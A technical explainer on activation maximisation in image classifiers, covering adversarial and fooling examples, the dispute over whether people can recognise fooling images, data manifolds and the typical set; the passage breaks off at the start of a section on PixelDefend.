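# Adversarial and Fooling Inputs in the Optimisation of Neural Network Activations

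## Searching for an input that excites a chosen part of a network

Activation maximisation is a method for studying a trained neural network. A researcher picks one part of the network, such as a single neuron or the score for one class of object, and searches for the input that activates that part most strongly. If the network works on images, the result is a picture, which the researcher treats as evidence of what the part detects. The method is often called feature visualisation when used this way.

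A search that maximises only the response of the chosen part often ends at an input that excites it very strongly but looks to a person like static or something unrelated. Researchers distinguish two kinds of failure, adversarial examples and fooling examples. An adversarial example is a real input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change the network's output without changing the input's meaning to a person. A fooling example is an input that the network scores with high confidence but that people do not recognise as anything relevant. A common explanation is that both lie in regions where real data almost never fall, and many remedies are meant to keep the search out of those regions.

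### The network as a fixed function

A neural network that classifies images is a mathematical function. It takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one, and returns a score for each class. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear step to each sum, such as changing negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the same image always produces the same scores.

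Each of these sums belongs to one unit (or neuron), and the value that the unit takes for a particular input is its activation. The units of the last layer correspond to the classes, and researchers call their raw values logits. A further function, the softmax, turns the logits S into probabilities:

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 5 and 0 give the first class a probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 0 and −5. A search can therefore raise a class's probability without raising its logit, by lowering the other logits.

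The chosen part can be a direction in a layer's activations as well as a single unit. Let φ(x) be the list of activations that a layer produces for the input x. The activation of unit i is the inner product ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, where e_i is a list with a one in place i and zeros elsewhere. Replacing e_i with any other list of numbers v gives ⟨φ(x), v⟩, which measures how far the layer's activations extend along the direction v. Directions deserve the same attention as units because Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the images that scored highest along random directions resembled one another about as much as the top images for single units did.

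Whatever the choice, call the quantity to be raised the target, f(x).

### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name. In its barest form the problem is to find

x* = argmax f(x)

that is, the input x at which f takes its largest value. The usual way to attempt this is gradient ascent. The search begins with some starting image, often random noise. The computer runs the image through the network to obtain f(x), then works backwards through the layers to obtain the gradient ∂f/∂x, which holds one number per pixel value: the rate at which f would change if that value rose slightly. It then moves every pixel a small distance in the direction that raises f,

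x ← x + η·∂f/∂x

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats the cycle until f stops rising or a fixed number of steps has passed.

Training uses nearly the same calculation. The computer takes the gradient of an error measure with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, while the images stay fixed. Activation maximisation changes the image instead and leaves the network's weights as they were.

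The function f generally has many separate peaks, so gradient ascent may stop at one that is not the highest. Erhan and his co-authors expected this to cause trouble, but when they started the search from nine different random images for each unit, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Their networks were small by later standards, trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of natural images. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) report in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, that different random starts often converge to similar pictures in later work too.

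The formula also needs a limit on the size of x. If a first-layer unit's activation is simply f(x) = w·x + b, its gradient is w everywhere, so each step adds ηw to the image and raises the activation by η‖w‖², without limit. Erhan and colleagues therefore searched only among inputs of a fixed length, ‖x‖ = ρ, and after each step rescaled the image to the average length of the examples in the dataset. For the first-layer unit, this search produces ρw/‖w‖, a picture of the unit's own weights. Fixing the length controls the overall strength of the pixel values and very little else, since static can have the same length as a photograph. Erhan and colleagues did not require the result to be a possible image. When they forced the pixel values for digits into the valid range, the pictures got worse, and they argued that a picture meant to show what a unit filters for might not need valid pixel values.

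### Why researchers do it

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. In activation maximisation, the experimenter likewise looks for what excites an artificial unit, but can compute how to improve each stimulus instead of guessing.

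Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection. They maximised S_c(x) − λ‖x‖², where S_c is the logit of class c and λ controls how strongly large pixel values are penalised. Parts of the class's appearance were visible in the resulting pictures. They chose the logit over the probability for the reason given above, and found that maximising the probability produced less clear pictures. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also maximise the logit, for the same reason, in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network.

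Whether to maximise the logit or the probability depends on the purpose. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image which maximises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also excite the unit for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, and may even excite it more. A researcher who wants to know what distinguishes the hartebeest unit therefore has reason to maximise the probability instead.

The method reached a wide public through Google. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described the technique behind DeepDream, a program that starts from an ordinary photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer already responds to, until animals and towers appear in the clouds. The same post showed that the method can reveal faults in what a network has learned. Images generated for the class "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with arms attached, and the team suggested that the network had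 perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A count of correct answers on similar photographs could easily have missed that fault. A search for "banana" that started from noise did not work very well until the team added a prior, a constraint that favours images with the statistics of natural ones.

### Real images and all possible images

There is a simpler way to find out what excites a unit, which is to run a large set of real images through the network and look at the ones with the highest activations. Szegedy and colleagues write this procedure as

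x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, over x in I

where I is a set of images from the data distribution that the network did not see in training. The formula looks almost identical to the one for activation maximisation. The difference lies entirely in the set over which the maximum runs. In a search over I, the answer is always a real image. A researcher may misread it, but it cannot turn out to be static unless static was in the collection. In a search over the whole input space, any arrangement of pixel values can be the answer.

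Every image in I is also a point in the whole space, so the best input in the whole space scores at least as high as the best real image. A higher score does not guarantee that the input is a better picture of what the unit detects.

Despite this risk, researchers synthesise images because real ones can be hard to interpret. Erhan and colleagues first considered looking through the dataset, but concluded that this restricted them "needlessly". They did not know how many top images to keep for each unit, or how to work out what those images had in common. Nguyen and colleagues add that a real image rarely isolates the cause of a response. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch was responsible. Researchers commonly look at the nine highest-scoring images, but these may show only one of several quite different things that excite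 the unit. A synthetic image avoids some of this ambiguity because, in principle, the search adds only what raises the target's activation.

The dataset method also leaves most possible inputs unexamined. Szegedy and his co-authors warn that an analysis on real images "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain", meaning all the other inputs that the network can accept. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28×28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels takes one of 256 levels of brightness, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible images, of which the MNIST training set contains 60,000.

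The proportion hardly changes even if every image within ten brightness levels of a training image at each pixel also counts as a real digit. There are at most about 10^1041 such images, still less than one part in 10^846 of the total. For a network that takes colour images of 227×227 pixels, like the one in the survey by Nguyen and his co-authors, the number of possible images has more than 370,000 digits. Gradient ascent does not pick images at random, so these counts do not prove that a search will go wrong, but they do show how much room it has to do so.

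### Where the real data lie

Real inputs occupy a small part of the input space. The data distribution, p(x), is the probability distribution they come from. Nobody can write it down for photographs or handwriting, and a dataset such as MNIST is only a sample from it. The data manifold is the lower-dimensional set near which real inputs are assumed to lie.

A collection of 698 images of one sculpted head illustrates the second idea. Each image has 64×64 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The images differ only in camera position, which takes two coordinates, and lighting, which takes one. They should therefore lie on a curved three-dimensional surface in that space. *Off-manifold* means away from such a surface, and almost any change that alters the pixels independently moves an image off it.

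Digits and photographs have no such short list of causes, but they too vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) illustrates this by applying principal component analysis to MNIST and to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a dataset varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

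| Dataset | Dimensions of the input | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

In CIFAR-10, the remaining 2,856 directions together account for only 5% of the variance. Real photographs vary little along these directions, but an unconstrained search can move along them as freely as along any others.

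These figures are linear approximations, not the dimension of the manifold. Principal components describe a flat subspace, and a curved set can need many flat dimensions to contain it. For example, sliding a digit sideways changes only its position, but the resulting images spread over many components. Methods that allow for curvature usually give much lower numbers. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports estimates far below the number of pixels for seven image datasets, including ImageNet. The exact values are less certain. For the digit 1 alone, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) cites an accepted range of 8 to 11 dimensions, but seven of the eight estimators it compares give values between 7.9 and 15.4, and the eighth gives 84.7.

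The phrase "the data manifold" is also a simplification, because it implies a single surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) finds that common image datasets fall into disconnected pieces, which correspond fairly well to the classes. In five of the six datasets examined, the estimated dimension also varies widely from class to class. Several separate surfaces of different dimensions therefore seem to describe the data better than one continuous surface. Even with these corrections, real images take up a very thin part of the space.

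The update rule contains f and its gradient but no term for p(x), so it favours images that resemble real data only to the extent that the resemblance raises the target. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gives an example of what can result. A network that classified ImageNet photographs about as well as others of its day labelled an image of white noise, like the static on an untuned television, "lion" with near certainty. The search that produced the paper's noise images did not use the gradient, however. It mutated pixels at random and kept the highest-scoring images.

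## Adversarial examples and fooling examples

The white noise that a network labelled "lion" is a fooling example. An adversarial example could be a photograph of a school bus that the network labelled correctly until someone slightly changed the pixel values. The network now labels it "ostrich", although people still see a school bus.

### What each definition requires

Let C(x) be the label that a network gives to the input x, and p_l(x) the probability that it gives to class l. An adversarial example is an input x′ that lies within a small distance of a real input x and gets a different label, C(x′) ≠ C(x), although a person sees the same thing in both. A fooling example is defined without reference to another input, as an x′ for which p_l(x′) is very high, often above 99%, although people recognise nothing in x′ that relates to l.

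| | Adversarial example | Fooling example |
|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | A real input | Noise, an average image or a random pattern |
| Distance allowed from the start | Small | Unlimited |
| What a person sees | The original object | Nothing relevant to the label |
| What the network does | Changes its label | Gives one label high confidence |

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues distinguish fooling examples from adversarial examples by starting point: activation maximisation often produces a fooling example from a random image, and easily produces an adversarial one from a real image. This works as a rule of thumb, but the starting point alone is not enough to classify the result. DeepDream also starts from a photograph, but its pictures are not adversarial examples, because the program may change the photograph a great deal and people can see the animals it adds.

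A hidden unit has no labels or probabilities, so its nearest equivalent of high confidence is an activation at least as high as those that real images produce.

Both definitions depend on what people see, and neither involves p(x). Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets", but a fairly probable altered photograph would still be an adversarial example if it met the four conditions.

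### The smallest change that alters a label

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" and found them by optimisation. They took an image x with m pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label l, and looked for a change r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The last condition, called a box constraint, keeps every pixel value in the valid range, so x + r is still an image. The solution is the image closest to x that the network labels l.

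This problem is hard to solve exactly. A label is also an awkward thing to optimise, because it stays constant over whole regions and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and his co-authors therefore solved a smoother version:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss, the error measure used in training, is low when the network gives l a high probability. The constant c sets how heavily the distortion counts. If c is very large, the best r is zero and the label does not change, but if c is very small, r can be much longer than necessary. The team tried different values of c, solving the problem for each with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser. They describe this as a search for the smallest c that yields the label l, but since c multiplies |r| here, the shortest r should come from the largest c that still yields it. The method would give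 the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). A neural network's loss is not convex, so the changes they found may be larger than necessary.

This is close to activation maximisation. The usual loss is −log p_l, and minimising c·|r| − log p_l(x + r) is the same as maximising

log p_l(x + r) − c·|r|

The target is the log-probability of class l, and the second term is a penalty that pulls the search towards one particular photograph. Simonyan and his co-authors also subtracted a penalty, but theirs, λ‖x‖², pulls the search towards an image whose values are all zero.

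The method succeeded on every image the team tried, in every network they studied, including AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier from 2012. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, √(Σ(x′_i − x_i)²/n), where n is the number of values. For AlexNet, the distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, a typical change of less than two levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The paper displays a random selection of these images. AlexNet labelled all the altered versions "ostrich", and the team had to magnify the differences tenfold to make them visible.

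The networks for handwritten digits needed larger changes, with average distortions between 0.058 and 0.14. Three of these networks were linear classifiers without any hidden layer, so adversarial examples do not require a deep network.

### Whether adversarial examples transfer

To test whether adversarial examples depend on the particular weights of one network, Szegedy and colleagues distorted the MNIST training images until a given network misclassified all of them, then ran the same images through other networks. The table shows some of the error rates. The three networks in its columns make almost no errors on the undistorted images (0%, 0% and 0.57%), so the distortion accounts for nearly all the errors shown.

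| Network the examples were made for | Average distortion | Error of network with two layers of 100 units | Error of network with two layers of 200 units | Error of autoencoder-based network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
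| Autoencoder-based | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |

(Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and here it supplies the features for a classifier.)

The paper describes the share of examples that transfer as "relatively large". That is true of the examples made for the linear classifier with strong weight decay, but those are also by far the most distorted. In the other rows, the rates range from 2% to about 20%. These are still higher than random noise would produce, since noise with a spread of 0.1 causes no errors in the two networks with hidden layers of 100 and 200 units.

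Some of the paper's other figures suggest more transfer than there is. The linear classifier with strong weight decay misclassifies 21.2% of the undistorted training images and 21.1% of the examples made for the network with layers of 100 units, so the second figure is no evidence of transfer.

In a further experiment, the team split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks on the first half and one on the second. They then made adversarial versions of the test images, on which all three networks normally have an error of about 2%. Examples made for one of the networks trained on the first half raised the error of the network trained on the second half to only 5.9%. When the team scaled the same changes up from a spread of about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size left it below 3%.

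The way the team made the examples plausibly explains the difference between 5.9% and 43%. The team searched for the smallest change that works, so each example lies just past the point where one particular network switches label. Another network may switch a little further along the same direction, so the direction transfers better than the individual image. In activation maximisation, a second network's agreement is therefore only weak evidence that an optimised image shows something real, because both networks may respond to the same invisible change.

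### Evolving images without a gradient

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognisable images. They used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive of the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. In each round, the algorithm picks an image from the archive at random, mutates it, and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher for any class than the archived image for that class, it replaces it. An image that evolved for one class can therefore become the starting point for another. The algorithm needs only the network's output probabilities.

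A mutation's effect on an image depends on the encoding, the form in which the algorithm stores the image. The team compared two encodings. The direct encoding stores every pixel value separately. The values start out random, and each mutation initially has a 10% chance of changing any given value. The indirect encoding stores a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Its units apply functions such as sines and Gaussians. A Gaussian of the horizontal coordinate makes the left half of the picture mirror the right, and a sine of the vertical coordinate makes the pattern repeat from top to bottom. One mutation to a CPPN can change the whole picture in a coordinated way.

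On MNIST, the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce images of static for every digit, which the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The CPPN images reached the same confidence within a few generations. They did not look like digits either, but they contained more strokes, some of them related to the digit. Images for 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

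ImageNet was harder for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the network's median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image of static that it classified with at least 99% confidence. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. That is about the same as the network's median confidence on real photographs it classified correctly, which was 86.7%. Its median across all 50,000 real photographs was 60.3%.

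The CPPN images did worst on dogs and cats, which have many classes in ImageNet. The team suggested that the network may have learned these breeds more precisely because it saw so many dogs and cats in training. Their other explanation was that the softmax may make high confidence harder to reach, because similar breeds, such as the Japanese spaniel and the Blenheim spaniel, compete for probability. Searching for a high logit instead would avoid this competition.

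The third method in the paper was ordinary gradient ascent. The team started from the average of the ImageNet images with a little noise added, and raised one class's probability until it reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were also unrecognisable, and they looked different from both kinds of evolved image. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example in their survey, in which gradient ascent from a random image, without any prior, produces a fine-grained pattern that the network classifies as "bell pepper".

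Evolution also finds fooling examples, so the gradient cannot be their only cause. Any search that rewards only the score may end at one. The encoding strongly affects which kind it finds. The direct encoding can represent every possible image, including every photograph, but evolution found static with it. With CPPNs, the same algorithm found clean, regular patterns for the same network. CPPNs can also encode recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder, who steer the evolution of CPPN images by choosing the ones they like, have bred images of recognisable objects, and the ImageNet network often gives these a fitting label. The visitors selected for recognisability, which the network's score did not reward.

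Nguyen and colleagues also used the CPPN images to test transfer between networks. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images on average, but both had at least 99% confidence in that label for only 6.1% of the images. The figures for the two MNIST networks were 46.0% and 27.3%. Networks with different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a later and more accurate classifier, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, random labels would match about 0.1% of the time. A good part of what evolution exploits must therefore be common to networks trained on the same photographs, and the rest is specific to one network.

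### Whether people can guess the label

A fooling example is by definition one that people do not recognise, and Nguyen and colleagues described theirs as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". They had not tested this on people, and they noted that some of the CPPN images make sense once one knows the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "chain-link fence" and "computer keyboard" look much like the real thing.

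Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested the claim in eight experiments, most of them with about 200 people recruited online. In the first, participants saw 48 CPPN images one at a time, each with the label that AlexNet had given it and another drawn at random from the rest of the set. They had to guess which label came from the machine. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and they tended to prefer the machine's label for 45 of the 48 images. In a harder version, participants chose among all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. The result was nearly the same (90%) when the instructions did not mention a machine and participants simply had to answer the question "What is this?"

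A group at the University of Bristol objected in the same year in a short paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019). The full version, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), points out that the 88% figure is a share of people, not of answers. With 48 labels, a participant who guesses will match the machine once on average, so two matches out of 48 were enough to count as above chance. The group calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine. The average participant matched the machine on 10.1% of the images, or about five out of 48, against 2.1% for guessing. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this test matched it on half of the images. Agreement was high for a few images, such as the chain-link fence, and at or below chance for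 21 of the 48.

In one of its own experiments, the Bristol group replaced the random wrong labels for ten of the images with labels that shared some visible feature with the image. Agreement fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the choices for a glowing orange curve were now "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". The network had classified it as "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, from 1,000 labels that included all four. In another experiment, the group used different images evolved for the same ten classes. Agreement was well above chance for the images that a separate set of people had judged most like the class, and below chance for those judged least like it, although the network was equally confident in both. So agreement on one image of a "penguin" does not mean that the network's concept of a penguin matches people's.

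How the images were generated also affected people's performance. Zhou and Firestone included eight images of static that evolved under the direct encoding, and people matched these to their labels 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They note that a small object is often visible near the centre on very close inspection. Dujmović and colleagues made new static by gradient ascent from random pixels until AlexNet or a later network, ResNet-18, assigned the chosen class more than 99% confidence. Participants saw five photographs of the class and had to pick which of three of these images matched it. They performed at chance overall, and not significantly better on any single image. They also did no better than chance on the static that evolved for MNIST.

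The Bristol group also tested people on 20 CPPN images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. Two networks picked at random agreed on these images more than 90% of the time, but people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance when the wrong labels were plausible. One might expect people to do better on such images, because an image that fools many networks should contain something more general than one network's quirks.

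Firestone reviewed the Bristol paper before publication, and the journal, eLife, published his comments with the reply from Dujmović and colleagues. He argued that he and Zhou had set out only to refute the word "totally", and that the new analysis also refuted it, since average agreement remained above chance in all their experiments. He also reported that Nguyen had written to them to say that the phrase "might have been an overstatement". Dujmović and colleagues replied that Zhou and Firestone's original paper had claimed much more, including "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine. Firestone accepted that participants performed at chance in the experiment with gradient-made static, but thought that the limits of human eyesight might explain it.

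Zhou and Firestone are right that many CPPN images for ImageNet are not totally unrecognisable. But the new experiments make it likely that people choose the label mostly by elimination, using a colour or curve that fits several classes, whereas the network picks one class from 1,000. People seem to find no such clues in static made by gradient ascent. This matters for activation maximisation because its standard form is gradient ascent on pixels.

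The dispute also shows that the definition of a fooling example needs to specify a test of recognition. Most of the 48 CPPN images are not fooling examples if people only have to pick the right label out of two, but most of the images probably are if people have to name the object without help. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants would have identified the images without some idea of the possible labels. The stricter test is better for feature visualisation, because a researcher looking at an optimised picture for a hidden unit has no list of labels to choose from and is trying to find out what the label should be.

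Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier's output cannot represent this difference, because its probabilities must add up to one over the classes it has, and it usually has no class for "none of these". Some fooling examples may look a little like a bagel and not at all like any of the other classes. That would make the label less strange, but it would not explain a confidence of 99.99%.

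### Borderline cases

Human judgement also blurs the other definition, which requires an adversarial change to preserve the input's meaning. Zhou and Firestone tested people on 100 handwritten digits altered to change a network's answer, in some cases by changing as many as 14% of the pixels. Participants had to identify the network's answer, and by the Bristol group's calculation they were right 16% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Another set of images altered only a small patch in the corner of a photograph, and the patch sometimes looked like a miniature of the wrong class. People chose the network's label over a random one for about 73% of those images. They could still see what the photograph showed, so these count as adversarial examples, but the altered part had a meaning of its own.

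Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that even subtle changes can have some effect on people. In an earlier experiment described by Dujmović and colleagues, participants saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds and their accuracy fell by less than ten percent, while networks misclassified the same photographs with high confidence. The phrase "its meaning to a person does not change" is therefore best read as describing what people say when they have time to look.

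Images that people can partly recognise pose a different difficulty. When Simonyan and colleagues maximised class scores, some images repeated recognisable parts many times, such as a fox's ears scattered across the image. No real fox looks like this, but the ears are relevant to the class, so the picture is not strictly a fooling example. Nguyen and colleagues found similar repetition in their CPPN images and removed some of the copies to test whether the repetition affected the network's confidence. Confidence fell for many images, though only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn the parts of objects rather than their overall structure, since a network that had learned the structure should give a lower score to an image with too many ears.

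In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues are more cautious about images made by optimising pixels. They note that adding another local feature anywhere in the image is an easy way to raise an activation, while arranging all the pixels into one coherent object is hard. The repetition might therefore come partly from the optimisation process. The experiment with removed copies does show that the network's score rises with the number of copies, but not that a whole fox would have no effect on the score.

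An optimised image can also be unrealistic without being a failure of either kind. If optimising a unit that responds to dogs' faces produced a face with oversized eyes and a very dark nose, people would recognise it and could see from the exaggeration which features raise the activation. Hubel and Wiesel's cell responded to a bar of light, a simpler stimulus than almost anything a cat sees outside a laboratory. The clearest case is the image that Erhan et al.'s search produces for a first-layer unit, which is a picture of the unit's own weights. It shows exactly what the unit computes, though it need not resemble any photograph.

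## What "low probability" means for an image or a text

Every photograph has a very low probability. Researchers usually express an image's probability under a model in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a more probable image has a lower figure. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 pixel values each, and the model used in *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) gives them 3.0 bits per dimension on average. That comes to 9,216 bits per image, or a probability of about 1 in 10^2774. An ordinary page of text also has a tiny probability, because a language model gives each next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the probability of the page is the product of them all.

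The claim that adversarial and fooling inputs have low probability must therefore compare them with real inputs, and it can mean three things. It can mean that the density p(x) is much smaller at such an input than at real inputs, that the input lies off the data manifold, or that randomly perturbing a real input would almost never produce it.

One of these claims can be true of an image while another is false. A photograph with faint random noise has low density and lies off the manifold, but it is easy to produce at random, since adding noise to a photograph always produces one. A photograph of a school bus lying on its roof is on the manifold, because a camera could take it, but its density is presumably low because such scenes are rare.

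For photographs, it is hard even to decide whether an image is off the manifold. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that different lenses distort images in different ways and compression leaves artefacts, so nobody can list exactly which changes a real photograph might contain. They avoided the problem by generating their own images, 60×60 pictures of curves that either cross themselves or do not. A network trained on 66 million of these pictures classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Adversarial pixel changes that are very hard to spot reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. They also attacked the network by searching through the settings of the program that draws the curves, which can produce only images on the manifold. The most effective of these attacks left accuracy at 94.8%. In this artificial dataset, nearly all the adversarial examples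 were off the manifold.

### Pockets and rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to explain how a network can do well on test images when nearly every test image has an adversarial example close by. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples have "extremely low probability" and yet are "dense (much like the rational numbers)". Rational numbers, which are fractions of two whole numbers, lie between any two points on the number line, but a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero chance of being rational. Similarly, a test set might contain no adversarial examples even though nearly every image in it has one nearby. They also described the adversarial "pockets" as hard to find by sampling at random around a given image, which is a claim about random perturbation and not about p(x).

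Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a working classifier. It sorts numbers into two classes, plus and minus, by this rule:

- a number belongs to plus if it is positive and irrational, or negative and rational
- a number belongs to minus if it is negative and irrational, or positive and rational

On randomly drawn test numbers, this classifier separates positive from negative perfectly, because the numbers are practically certain to be irrational. But every test number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier gets all of those wrong. The analogy is consistent, but Tanay and Griffin object that it doesn't explain why a deep network would learn such a strange rule or what would create the pockets. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that the high non-linearity of deep networks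 makes such pockets possible.

The analogy also fails mathematically. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so if an altered image gets the wrong label by some margin, every image close enough to it gets the same label. The adversarial example therefore sits inside a region with some volume, whereas the rational numbers fill no interval. At most, "dense" can mean that regions of wrongly labelled images come close to nearly every real image. A single boundary running near the data, as Tanay and Griffin propose, would be enough for that, without isolated pockets.

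### Why random noise misses

The MNIST experiments support the claim that adversarial examples are hard to find at random. Crafted distortions of 0.058 per pixel made one network misclassify every image, but the same network made no errors under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Geometry accounts for most of this difference. A digit has 784 pixels, so a distortion of 0.058 per pixel has a total length of 0.058 × √784, or about 1.6. Suppose the boundary at which the label changes is flat and lies at that distance. Noise of 0.1 per pixel has a total length of about 2.8, which would be enough to cross the boundary if all of it pointed straight at it. But the noise spreads evenly over 784 perpendicular directions, and its component along any one of them has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The boundary is therefore 16 standard deviations away, and the noise will practically never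 cross it. Tanay and Griffin also explain that a random perturbation in a high-dimensional space is unlikely to move an image in the direction of the boundary.

A flat boundary at a fixed distance is a simplification. It predicts practically no errors for noise of 0.3, but noise of that size caused errors on 5% of the images in the experiment. Some images presumably lie closer to the boundary than average, and real boundaries curve. Even so, Szegedy and colleagues found that the network still classified 51% of the digits correctly under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes them hardly readable.

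This argument does not apply to fooling examples. A classifier labels every possible image, and nearly all possible images look like static, so the region assigned to each label must, on average, consist almost entirely of static. Fooling examples must also receive a label with high confidence, which restricts them to smaller regions whose size depends on the network. Evolutionary search quickly found static that was classified with high confidence for every MNIST digit but for only a few ImageNet classes, so fooling inputs may fill large regions for some networks and small ones for others. Both static and adversarial images normally have low density, but the noise experiments show only that adversarial examples are hard to find by chance.

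### The typical set

A point's density can be a poor guide to whether it resembles a typical sample, even when the distribution is known exactly. Consider a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so it is highest at the origin. But the squared length of a sample is the sum of 3,072 squares, each with mean 1, so a typical sample lies about √3072, or 55.4, from the origin. The density at that distance is lower than at the origin by a factor of e^1536, or about 10^667. Yet about 99.7% of samples lie between 53.3 and 57.5 from the origin, and practically none lie close to it.

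This is because probability is density multiplied by volume. Halving the distance from the origin, from 55.4 to 27.7, raises the density by a factor of about 10^500. But a ball with half the radius has only 1/2^3072 of the volume, a reduction by a factor of about 10^925, which far outweighs the gain in density.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution never look like it.

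The region where samples actually fall is the typical set. Let H be the entropy of the distribution, which is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. An input is in the typical set if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. An input can therefore fail the condition by being too improbable or too probable. For the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the condition becomes

½ · |‖x‖² − d| ≤ ε

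which describes a shell of radius √d. Across samples, −log p(x) varies around H with a standard deviation of about 39. At the origin it is 1,536 below H, so the most probable point is also an extremely untypical one.

Text works the same way, although it consists of separate tokens and so has probabilities instead of densities. In a language with two words, A and B, where each word of a text is independently A with a probability of 90%, the most probable text of 100 words is A repeated 100 times. It is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times more probable than any particular text with ten Bs. But about 17 trillion texts have exactly ten Bs, and their combined probability is 13%, compared with 0.003% for the text of only As. Researchers who optimise prompts often measure fluency by cross-entropy, the average of −log p per token, but very low values can also come from repetitive text instead of natural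 prose.

### PixelDefend: measuring the density of adversarial images

To find out whether adversarial images really have low density, one needs a model of p(x). Song and colleagues used a PixelCNN, which treats an image much as a language model treats a text. It goes through the pixel values in order, row by row, and predicts each from those before it:

p(x) = ∏ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

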